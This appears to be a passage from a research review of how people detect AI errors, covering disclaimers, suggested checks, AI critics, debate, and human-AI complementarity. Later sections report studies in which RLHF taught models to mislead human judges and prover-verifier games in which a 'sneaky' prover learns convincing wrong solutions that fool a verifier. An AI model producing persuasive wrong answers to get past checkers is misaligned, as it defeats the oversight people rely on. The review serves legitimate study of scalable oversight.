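The table gives the results for the logic questions, only for cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The last two columns give d′ and c, calculated from the other two.

| What came with the advice | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Discrimination (d′) | Acceptance bias (c) |
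|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Shaded words | 62% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Answer left unstated | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.07 |

Only the disclaimer clearly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice. The other two designs mostly made people more suspicious of all advice, good or bad.

This result is surprisingly good for a one-sentence boilerplate disclaimer, and there are reasons to doubt it. Bo and colleagues tested three designs on two tasks, so one success could easily be luck. Participants weren't supposed to look anything up, so the reminder to verify could only make them think again. The disclaimer also didn't work on the jar task. If following the advice means moving more than halfway towards it, the disclaimer raised the catch rate there from 39% to 47% and the false alarm rate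 from 20% to 26%. d′ stayed at about 0.6, so people became warier without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times, in a session that typically took ten minutes. Bo and colleagues warn that people who see it repeatedly may learn to ignore it, as hospital staff learn to ignore frequent false alarms.

A warning icon did worse in an experiment with 477 people. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had each participant ask one question of an AI health assistant that always gave false information. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second group had to click a button to check the answer before going on, a third had the option to click it, and a fourth had no warning or button.

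*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that an icon for checking the assistant's answers lowered trust only among people who clicked it. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so. People also found the assistant more credible when it was chattier, even when it made claims such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy.

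People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful. More importantly, every answer was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The experiment can't show whether the button helps people tell false answers from true ones or just makes them suspicious of both.

### Suggested searches

The best test of suggested searches is in *Beyond the Chat* (2023), which describes a text editor with a built-in GPT-4 chatbot. When the chatbot proposes an edit that adds new information, the editor warns that nobody has verified it and offers a "Verify" button. Clicking the button lists searches, each of which opens in Google with one more click.

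The warning depends on whether the information is new, not whether it is likely to be wrong. Newness is much easier for a model to judge. When the researchers checked 200 edits by hand, they agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of them. So the warning doesn't show people where the errors are, but it saves them from checking edits that only fix grammar.

Thirty-five people used the editor to tailor a travel agency's emails to customers going to Madagascar, Jordan or Malaysia. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to put subtle factual errors in about half of its suggestions. People kept 43.5% of the false edits out of their emails when they had the warnings and searches, compared with 23.4% when they didn't.

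People opened at least one of the suggested searches in 94% of the checks they started, and checks took an average of 44 seconds. Most said the searches were enough to verify most or all of the edits, though some had to adapt a search or run another.

Afterwards, participants audited emails that someone else had edited. Everything the AI had written was highlighted, and they had to mark each piece as verified, incorrect or uncertain. With the warnings and searches available during editing, people prevented or detected 73% of the errors across both stages. If editing stopped about 44% of the errors, the auditors must have found roughly half of the rest. Some of that gain probably comes from having a second person look at the email, and from giving that person no task other than checking.

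The study has two main weaknesses. Participants edited first without the tools and then with them, so by the second task they may already have learned that the chatbot made things up. The researchers also report how many false edits people dismissed but not how many accurate ones, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from people getting better at telling the two apart and how much from their becoming more suspicious of all edits.

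### A check that would expose the error

Some suggested checks can reveal much more than others. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes a tool, TiCoder, that tries to choose revealing ones. A programmer asks for code, and a model writes several versions along with some tests. TiCoder runs every test on every version, picks the test that best separates the versions and asks the programmer what the result should be. It then discards the versions that give a different result.

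One task was to write a function that accepts two runs of lowercase letters joined by a single underscore and rejects everything else. One of the AI's versions wrongly allowed a capital letter at the start. Here is how three possible checks would fare against that mistake:

| Check | Correct code | Faulty code | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please verify this code" | – | – | Nothing yet, because she still has to think of a test |
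| Try `ab_cd` | Accepts it | Accepts it | Nothing, because both versions pass |
| Try `Ab_cd` | Rejects it | Accepts it | The faulty code breaks the rule |

Trying `ab_cd` feels like a real check, and a user who runs it may become more confident in faulty code. Many participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study ran this kind of check (see "Do professionals and people supervising AI agents catch more?"). A user who knows what she asked for can answer the question about `Ab_cd` without reading the code or guessing where it might fail.

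TiCoder scores each test by how evenly it splits the versions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\min(\text{versions that pass},\ \text{versions that fail})}{\max(\text{versions that pass},\ \text{versions that fail})}$$

With three versions, a test that all of them pass scores 0, and a test that one passes and two fail scores 0.5. An even split scores 1, because either answer from the user eliminates half of the versions. This only works if the versions disagree, because if they all contain the same mistake, every test that would expose it scores 0.

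Fifteen programmers tried TiCoder on three tasks, each of which required them to find the one correct program among five. They were significantly more likely to judge the code correctly when they first decided whether two tests shown by TiCoder should pass or fail, and they took no longer overall.

Part of the benefit came from having less to read, because TiCoder removed one or two of the four faulty programs before people saw the code if they answered its questions correctly. The researchers had also picked tasks for which the model could write useful tests, so the experiment shows that good checks help, but not how often a model can write one that catches its own mistake.

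An AI tutor that suggests what to test without writing the tests may help less than general-purpose AI. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026) compared the two among 18 novice programmers. Those with general-purpose AI wrote more tests and found their tools more helpful, though most differences in test quality could be due to chance. The experiment did not measure how many AI mistakes people caught.

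There is little direct evidence on concrete checks, mainly one small experiment with searches and one with test cases, both using models from 2023 or earlier. No experiment seems to have given ordinary users a chatbot's answer along with a sum to redo, though this would be easy to run. For example, if the chatbot says that a 20% price rise followed by a 20% cut brings a price back to where it started, it could suggest trying this with $100, which rises to $120 and then falls to $96.

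### Making people think first

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people stop and think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) is the best-known test of them. Participants looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. These three designs worked about equally well, so the table combines them.

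| | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced to click, wait or choose first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

When people were forced to think, their success rate on meals where the AI was wrong more than tripled, but they still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions. The figures imply that the catch rate rose from 36% to 52% and the false alarm rate from about 28% to 33%. That would raise d′ from roughly 0.2 to 0.5 and reduce the bias toward accepting suggestions, so people may have become somewhat better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, as well as warier.

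Bo and colleagues' experiment is less encouraging. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, which already makes people think first, and leaving the AI's answer unstated was meant to make them think harder. In the jar task, people had to do the last step of the AI's calculation themselves to see its recommendation. They rejected good and bad advice equally often (55% of the time for each), which is a d′ of zero. Many probably decided the calculation wasn't worth doing and kept their own estimate.

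Forcing people to answer questions about the AI's work has also had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks. For each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft, and three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as an incorrect step. Before judging the work, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a comparison group did neither.

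In a study by Ghosh and colleagues, people who looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than people who answered what-if questions, but neither group differed clearly from people who had no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the people who looked for assumptions had lower odds of judging the work correctly than those with no questions. So the conclusion that looking for assumptions reduces overreliance is based mostly on a comparison with the what-if questions, which may have made people worse at the task.

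Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, but the people who answered them missed the most errors. Companies that choose such features by asking users what they like may therefore pick ones that don't help users catch mistakes.

### Assistants that ask questions

An assistant can also ask people questions during the conversation, in the hope that they will learn to judge claims for themselves. They need some skill at this to catch the assistant's mistakes.

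In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people over four weeks to see whether talking to an AI builds this skill. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news pictures with headlines were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with an assistant based on GPT-4o, judged them again, and judged new ones without help. The assistant looked up each headline and tried to persuade people of the right answer. The researchers had removed the items that the assistant got wrong.

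The assistant raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. But their accuracy on new items, straight after the conversation, was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the drop came from fake items. People seem to have become worse at telling real items from fake ones, rather than just more willing to believe the news, because they didn't get better at recognising real items.

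Rani and colleagues measured this fall by comparing people just after they used the assistant in week 4 with the same people just after they used it in week 0. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* wrongly describes it as a fall from how people did before the study started. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, had fallen by only 6.8 points by week 4, which could be due to chance. So people may have been tired, or still in the habit of relying on the assistant, without having lost any lasting skill. The study also had no group without AI, so the assistant may not have caused the drop.

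In the transcripts, people whose assistant asked more guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fake items afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), although they did no better during the conversation. Danry told MIT News that assistants which "ask" help people learn, while those which "tell" foster reliance. That may be right, but this experiment didn't compare the two kinds of assistant. The researchers looked at up to 21 kinds of behaviour in the conversations, so a correlation this weak could easily be due to chance. People whose assistant asked more guiding questions were also more accurate before it said anything, so those who were already good at spotting fakes may have had different conversations.

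Explanations can also teach people, if they address the mistake people are likely to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 628 people. Some were told why the AI's choice was better than the one a person would probably have made. They became better at making decisions without help than people who got ordinary explanations, and were no less accurate while using the AI.

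### Lessons about where AI fails

Training takes the most time, but a person can apply it to any chatbot. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models work and fail, then practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out important information and so tended to produce poor answers.

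The 76 pupils who had taken the workshop rejected 49% of the vague prompts and 26% of the good ones. The 40 pupils who had not taken it rejected 33% and 21%. Their ability to tell vague prompts from good ones, measured by d′, was about 0.6 with the workshop and 0.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearest effect on prompts was therefore that pupils rejected more of them. The workshop had a stronger effect on what pupils did next. After using a vague prompt, those who had taken the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

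The school assigned whole classes to the workshop instead of choosing pupils at random, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in ways besides the training. Clerc and colleagues also didn't test whether pupils checked facts against other sources.

A more specific approach is to teach people which questions a particular model gets wrong. When Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-3.5, it didn't make people's answers more accurate. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may realise that the AI is likely to be wrong and still not know the right answer. They repeated the lesson with 20 people, but asked them whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. After reading descriptions of the model's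 strengths and weaknesses, 18 of the 20 people got better at predicting when it would fail.

After the lesson, participants' accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% for elementary maths but fell from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios. They seem to have applied some of the descriptions to the wrong questions. The participants were mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They saw the same questions before and after the lesson, and there was no control group, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions twice.

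There is also a limit to how much such lessons can achieve, which depends on how a model's errors are distributed. Stringham and colleagues use two measures for a type of question:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{wrong answers of this type}}{\text{all wrong answers}} \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{wrong answers of this type}}{\text{right answers of this type}}$$

A type counted as worth teaching if the model gave at least one wrong answer for every two right ones (an error ratio of at least 0.5). In a set of school maths problems, five types met this standard for GPT-3.5 and together covered 38% of its errors. Only one type met it for GPT-4o, a better model, and that type covered 11% of its errors.

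Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a user has learned to reject every answer of one type. If that type has a coverage of 11% and an error ratio of 0.5, she rejects 11 wrong answers and 22 right ones. However well she has learned this rule, it lets her catch only 11% of the errors, because the other 89 are in answers it doesn't cover.

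## Does a second AI help people judge the first?

A second AI can help people judge the first by showing them evidence. If it gives them answers or verdicts instead, they mostly move towards its view. Fact-checkers made fewer mistakes when they saw web pages and quotations an AI had found. In the largest experiment, suggested answers hardly changed people's overall accuracy, but people did much worse on the items the AI got wrong.

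Someone checking an answer may not know what could be wrong with it or what else the answer could be. A critic, which is a second AI, might point out possible faults. A list of alternatives or a debate between two AIs might show her other answers to consider. But these helpers make mistakes too, so she has to judge their output as well as the original answer.

### Critics for code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes AI critics that OpenAI trained to find problems in AI-written code. On code containing errors a model had made naturally, the critics' comments were preferred to people's comments in 63% of comparisons. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. They found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless", although most of that data wasn't code.

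The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as a critic working alone, but reported fewer nonexistent ones. The experiment measured what paid reviewers wrote about the code, so it doesn't show how many bugs an ordinary programmer would fix after glancing at a critic's comments.

### Debate before human judges

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It works only if true arguments tend to be more convincing than false ones.

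Early studies of debate had mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates didn't help people answer questions about a long text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges in this situation. Without a hidden text, AI judges who saw a debate didn't consistently do better than those who answered the question directly.

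Carro and colleagues then tested debate on people who weren't experts in the subject. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as whether an established market for supersonic aircraft existed in the 1970s. Each judge chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

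This is encouraging, but guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the judges were still often wrong after a debate. The percentages also imply that there were only about 92 judges in the debate group. These judges happened to start about 10 points below the group with a single adviser, so they had more room to improve.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar result for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Among judges who began with mainstream views, a single adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

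An adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline to compare debate against, because following its advice is no better than guessing. A real chatbot usually gives its own best answer, and the user knows that this answer is probably right.

### Judges who know that the AI is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this more realistic case in two experiments. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always right, and chose questions so that it was right on 75% of them. The questions each had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone speaks.

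In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and could change their answers. Half first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. That half finished with 73% of answers right, compared with 69% for the other half, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone got 75% right, more than either group.

People who read both arguments did clearly better on the questions the AI had got wrong. If the whole 4-point difference came from these questions, which made up a quarter of the total, the gain on them would be about 16 points. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison in advance. They found no matching loss when the AI was right. Most two-sided explanations written by the answering system had worse results (see "Does showing the reasoning help?").

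In 72 cases, people got the right answer even though the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the AI switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got the AI to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or did both. These methods may work less well with newer models if they contradict themselves less often.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also got six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. One task was to choose between two Lojban translations of "I could do nothing but cry", and the first of GPT-4's six questions was about the exact meaning of the word "klaku".

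The research questions didn't help. People who had them got 73% right, and people without them got 74%. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. Some people found nothing against the answer and took that as a sign that it was right. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

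Poor suggestions were part of the problem. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to review the research questions for the answers GPT-4 had got wrong. The experts thought only 39% of the questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Many would also have taken a long time to research.

### Three answers, or a task in pieces

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) is by far the largest test of AI assistance, with 35,613 judgements by 416 people on 3,957 items. For many items, people judged an AI's behaviour, such as whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a task. Others were factual questions, puzzles or choices between two chatbot replies.

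Some people worked without help, and the others had one of two kinds:

- **A list of answers.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. People saw them in random order, without the model's ranking or confidence.
- **Subtasks.** Gemini 3 Flash split the item into smaller questions. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could change, and left the rest for them. It then either split the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review.

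Three people judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted. The table compares the accuracy of those answers with the accuracy of the same models answering separately, without people. The figures for items that the model got right follow from the other figures.

| Condition | All items | Items the model got right | Items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
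| List of answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

When Sonnet was wrong, people with the list were right roughly 280 times, compared with roughly 500 times for people without help. They made up for most of these losses by agreeing with Sonnet more often when it was right, which is why help appears to make little difference in the overall figures.

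The robot tasks show how this could affect safety. People made the right decision on 89.7% of unsafe detailed plans without help, compared with 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with subtasks. They became more accurate on safe plans, so they seem to have become more willing to approve plans.

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people to conditions at random. Differences between the groups could therefore explain some of the results, but they are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because a less able group would probably also have done worse on the items the model got right.

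People without help answered the items themselves and had no model answer to correct, so the 36.7% also isn't a catch rate. The drop to 20.6% shows how far people's answers moved towards the model's. No group saw only one answer, so the drop doesn't show that a list is worse than a single answer. People shown a single answer might have missed even more.

The effect also varied between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on 120 questions about when to treat groups of people differently. On questions that required a web search, the list lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. One reason may be that the model couldn't search the web when it wrote the list, although it could when it answered the same questions separately.

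### Why people passed over the right answer

A list should help most when the model's top answer is wrong and another answer on the list is right. But in those cases, of the people who picked an answer from the list, only 11% chose the right one on the deception items and 16% on the choices between chatbot replies.

An earlier experiment suggested that people pass over right answers because of the order in which they see them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people GPT-5 mini's two likeliest answers to questions it was unsure about. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right. But when Shi and colleagues shuffled the order, people still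 passed over the right answers.

The reasons on the list may have revealed which answer the model favoured. In one item, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders fitted their demographic group. The chatbot replied "statistically less likely", which assumed the user was male, but then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people without help recognised that the second message was deceptive. On Sonnet's list, the reason for "no" (not deceptive) was that the message was truthful. The reason for "yes" was only that "one could argue" the earlier reply implied the user was male. Two of the three people who saw the list answered "no".

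This list gave both answers, but it argued for one and only mentioned the other. How strongly the model argued for each answer depended on which one it judged to be right, so its mistake affected both arguments. In a debate, each side has to make the best case it can, which may be why debate has had better results.

Subtasks failed differently, because they often left people with little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and 86.5% of sessions had no blanks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers.

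The choice of subtasks can also favour one answer. One item asked people to choose between two replies to a user who worried that streaming had changed the art of writing. One of Gemini's subtasks was to decide which reply did more to validate the user's concern. Gemini filled in "Option B" both there and for the better reply overall. All three people with this help chose B, whereas the original user and all three people without help had preferred A. The new raters hadn't seen the earlier conversation, so B may have been a reasonable choice, but the subtasks had presented Gemini's preference for B in several steps instead of one.

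Sometimes the subtasks don't address the question being judged. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, some items were about whether an AI in a conversation was behaving deceptively. GPT-5 mini split these into questions about the content of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none about deception. Subtasks didn't improve accuracy on any of the three sets of deception items.

### Evidence without a verdict

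The best results come from an AI helper that didn't show people its opinion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. They also built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people.

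The AI was less accurate when it was unsure. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the same answer. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide these sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

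The researchers then gave nine groups different parts of the AI's work on the sentences it was unsure about, and compared them with a group that had no help. Accuracy was clearly higher only in the group that saw the search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

- When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help.
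- When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were right up to 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did clearly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Another group saw two complete sets of work from the AI, one for the sentence being accurate and one against. This one-turn debate neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored it. Evidence alone worked well, which fits what Irons and colleagues found with source passages (see "Do citations and source passages help?").

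When people who saw the evidence decided the doubtful sentences and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individuals without help were right about 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and combining their verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3%. By then, showing people the evidence no longer made a clear difference, and showing them the AI's full work with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Organisations that give their checkers an AI helper would therefore need to retest the helper as the checkers gain experience.

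### Helpers that make different mistakes

A helper can expose an error only if it doesn't make the same error itself. Suppose that one AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong, and a second AI, also right 80% of the time, answers the same questions. If e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and φ is the correlation between their errors, the share of questions that both get wrong is

$$e_1 e_2 + \varphi\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

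A φ of 0 means the two AIs' errors are unrelated, and a φ of 1 means both AIs fail on exactly the same questions.

| Correlation of errors (φ) | First AI's errors that the second disputes (of 20) | Share wrong when both AIs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 6% |
| 0.41 | 9.4 | 13% |
| 0.60 | 6.4 | 16% |
| 1 | 0 | 20% |

The two middle rows use correlations that Shi and colleagues measured. Sonnet's errors correlated with Gemini's at 0.60, and the errors of people without help correlated with either model's at 0.41. So two models from different companies still shared many of their mistakes. If a second chatbot gives the same answer, that is some evidence the answer is right, but much weaker evidence than if the two made unrelated mistakes. Using the same model twice is probably worse still, as with the research questions that GPT-4 wrote about its own answers. Shared errors are also a risk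 when developers use AI checkers in training (see "Can models be trained to give answers that are cheap to check?").

Even when the two sides make different mistakes, someone still has to work out which is right. In every row of the table, the second AI disputes as many right answers as wrong ones. Shi and colleagues calculated that always choosing correctly between Sonnet's answers and those of people without help would give 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. They then tried to choose automatically, mostly by comparing how confident each side was. Across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and kinds of help, even the best rule for each combination did slightly worse on average than always using the more accurate side.

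People can sometimes judge for themselves whether to trust their own answer or the AI's, as long as they can answer some questions that the AI gets wrong. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than people who answered incorrectly (4.5 against 5.6 on average). They suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. That strategy catches fewer errors as models improve on the questions people can already answer.

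## Can models be trained to give answers that are cheap to check?

Developers can train a model to give answers that are easier to check, but the clearest evidence comes from school maths problems. In OpenAI's 2024 experiment, a model trained to give solutions that were both correct and easy to check gained only half as much accuracy as one trained just to be correct. A 2026 method avoids nearly all of that loss of accuracy, but its inventors didn't test it on people.

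### Training on approval

Companies usually train chatbots partly on people's opinions of their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores higher. OpenAI warned, in its work on models that criticise their own answers, that training on human ratings may produce answers that look good but contain errors people systematically miss.

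The risk is greatest on questions the model can't answer, because training can raise its score there only by making its wrong answers more convincing.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two small models of the time. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs. For each task, people judged answers the model gave to the same 250 questions before and after the training. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, while 10 students had 10 minutes to judge each program and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

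Wen and colleagues trained the first model twice, once with a reward model built for this task and once with a reward model built from general ratings of chatbots. The catch rates below are 100% minus the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

| Task and reward | Catch rate before | Catch rate after | All answers misjudged before | All answers misjudged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 59% | 35% | 43% | 59% |
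| Passages, general reward | 53% | 30% | 41% | 48% |
| Programs | 70% | 52% | 31% | 46% |

The models were right about as often as before. With the general reward, about half the answers were wrong, so these figures imply that d′ fell from roughly 0.5 to 0.1. People became worse at telling wrong answers from right ones, and also more willing to accept answers. They were still trying, since they spent slightly longer on each program after the training and wrote slightly more tests.

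Before the training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited something irrelevant. Afterwards they were more consistent, and some contained invented statistics that people believed. The programs became harder to read, so people relied more on running a few tests. Wrong programs tended to pass those tests, because Wen and colleagues had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and people's own tests were mostly simple too. When they rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

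### Flaws in that experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later went through the code and described serious problems in an ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The training software had cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 87% of cases, and the reward model wasn't given the passage. The training could therefore still reward answers that sounded right, but it had almost no way to reward correct ones.

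The three critics reran the version with the general reward, giving both models the full passage and using a newer language model that could read it. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50% as before. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The cuts therefore explain why the model learned so little, but they may not explain why accuracy fell in the original result.

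The critics didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the test with people. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because real raters don't have time to read a long passage for every answer.

The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but better evidence of what happens when graders can't check the answers. This also happens outside the laboratory, since most people who give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up won't have opened its sources. The critics accept that training on feedback from users, rather than paid raters, has already created incentives to mislead people in real products.

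### Prover–verifier games

Rewarding correct answers removes a model's incentive to persuade, but it doesn't encourage working that people can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school maths problems and rewarded only the final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

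A prover–verifier game is a training method in which one model, the prover, learns to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. Anil, Zhang and colleagues introduced it for yes-or-no questions in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). They rewarded the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", even when the correct answer was "no".

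In one example, the verifier has to decide whether a picture contains a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of a spot in the picture, and the verifier learned to look there. If the picture has no blue plus sign, the prover can only point to the spot that looks most like one, and the verifier rejects it. A good method of checking is complete, meaning that some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is "yes", and sound, meaning that no prover can do so when the answer is "no".

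Anil and colleagues showed that the order of play matters. If the prover must commit to a strategy first, its best choice is to send messages that reveal nothing, because the verifier would use any information to identify the cases where the answer is "no". If the verifier can choose its strategy after seeing the problem, it can choose the right answer and ignore the prover. The game reliably leads to sound checking when the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem, because its strategy must then work against whatever the prover sends.

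Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to written maths solutions. They used one prover with two roles. In the helpful role, it should write correct, convincing solutions, and in the sneaky role, it should write incorrect, convincing ones. Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier on solutions whose final answers they can check against a key, until it scores correct solutions above incorrect ones.
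2. They train the prover on other problems, giving it one of the two roles at random each time and rewarding it according to the verifier's score.
3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again, with both models reset to their original state.

The models are reset between rounds, so only the data change. In each new round, the verifier trains on tricks that got past it in the previous one, so the sneaky prover has to produce subtler ones.

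Let s be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward that worked best was

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } s > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -s & \text{if } s > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } s \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The helpful prover is supposed to write correct solutions, and the sneaky prover incorrect ones. If a solution scores 2 points above average, the helpful prover gets +2 for a correct solution and −2 for an incorrect one, and the sneaky prover gets the opposite.

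Under the last line, a helpful prover oddly loses a full point for a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing, but only half a point for an incorrect one that scores 0.5 above average. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put convincingness ahead of correctness. When they tried the reverse, the two roles quickly developed different writing styles, so the verifier could probably tell them apart by style without learning to check the maths.

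OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky solutions changed between rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly made Shawna 9 but wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in that solution is right, so a reader has to compare the solution with the question to find the mistake.

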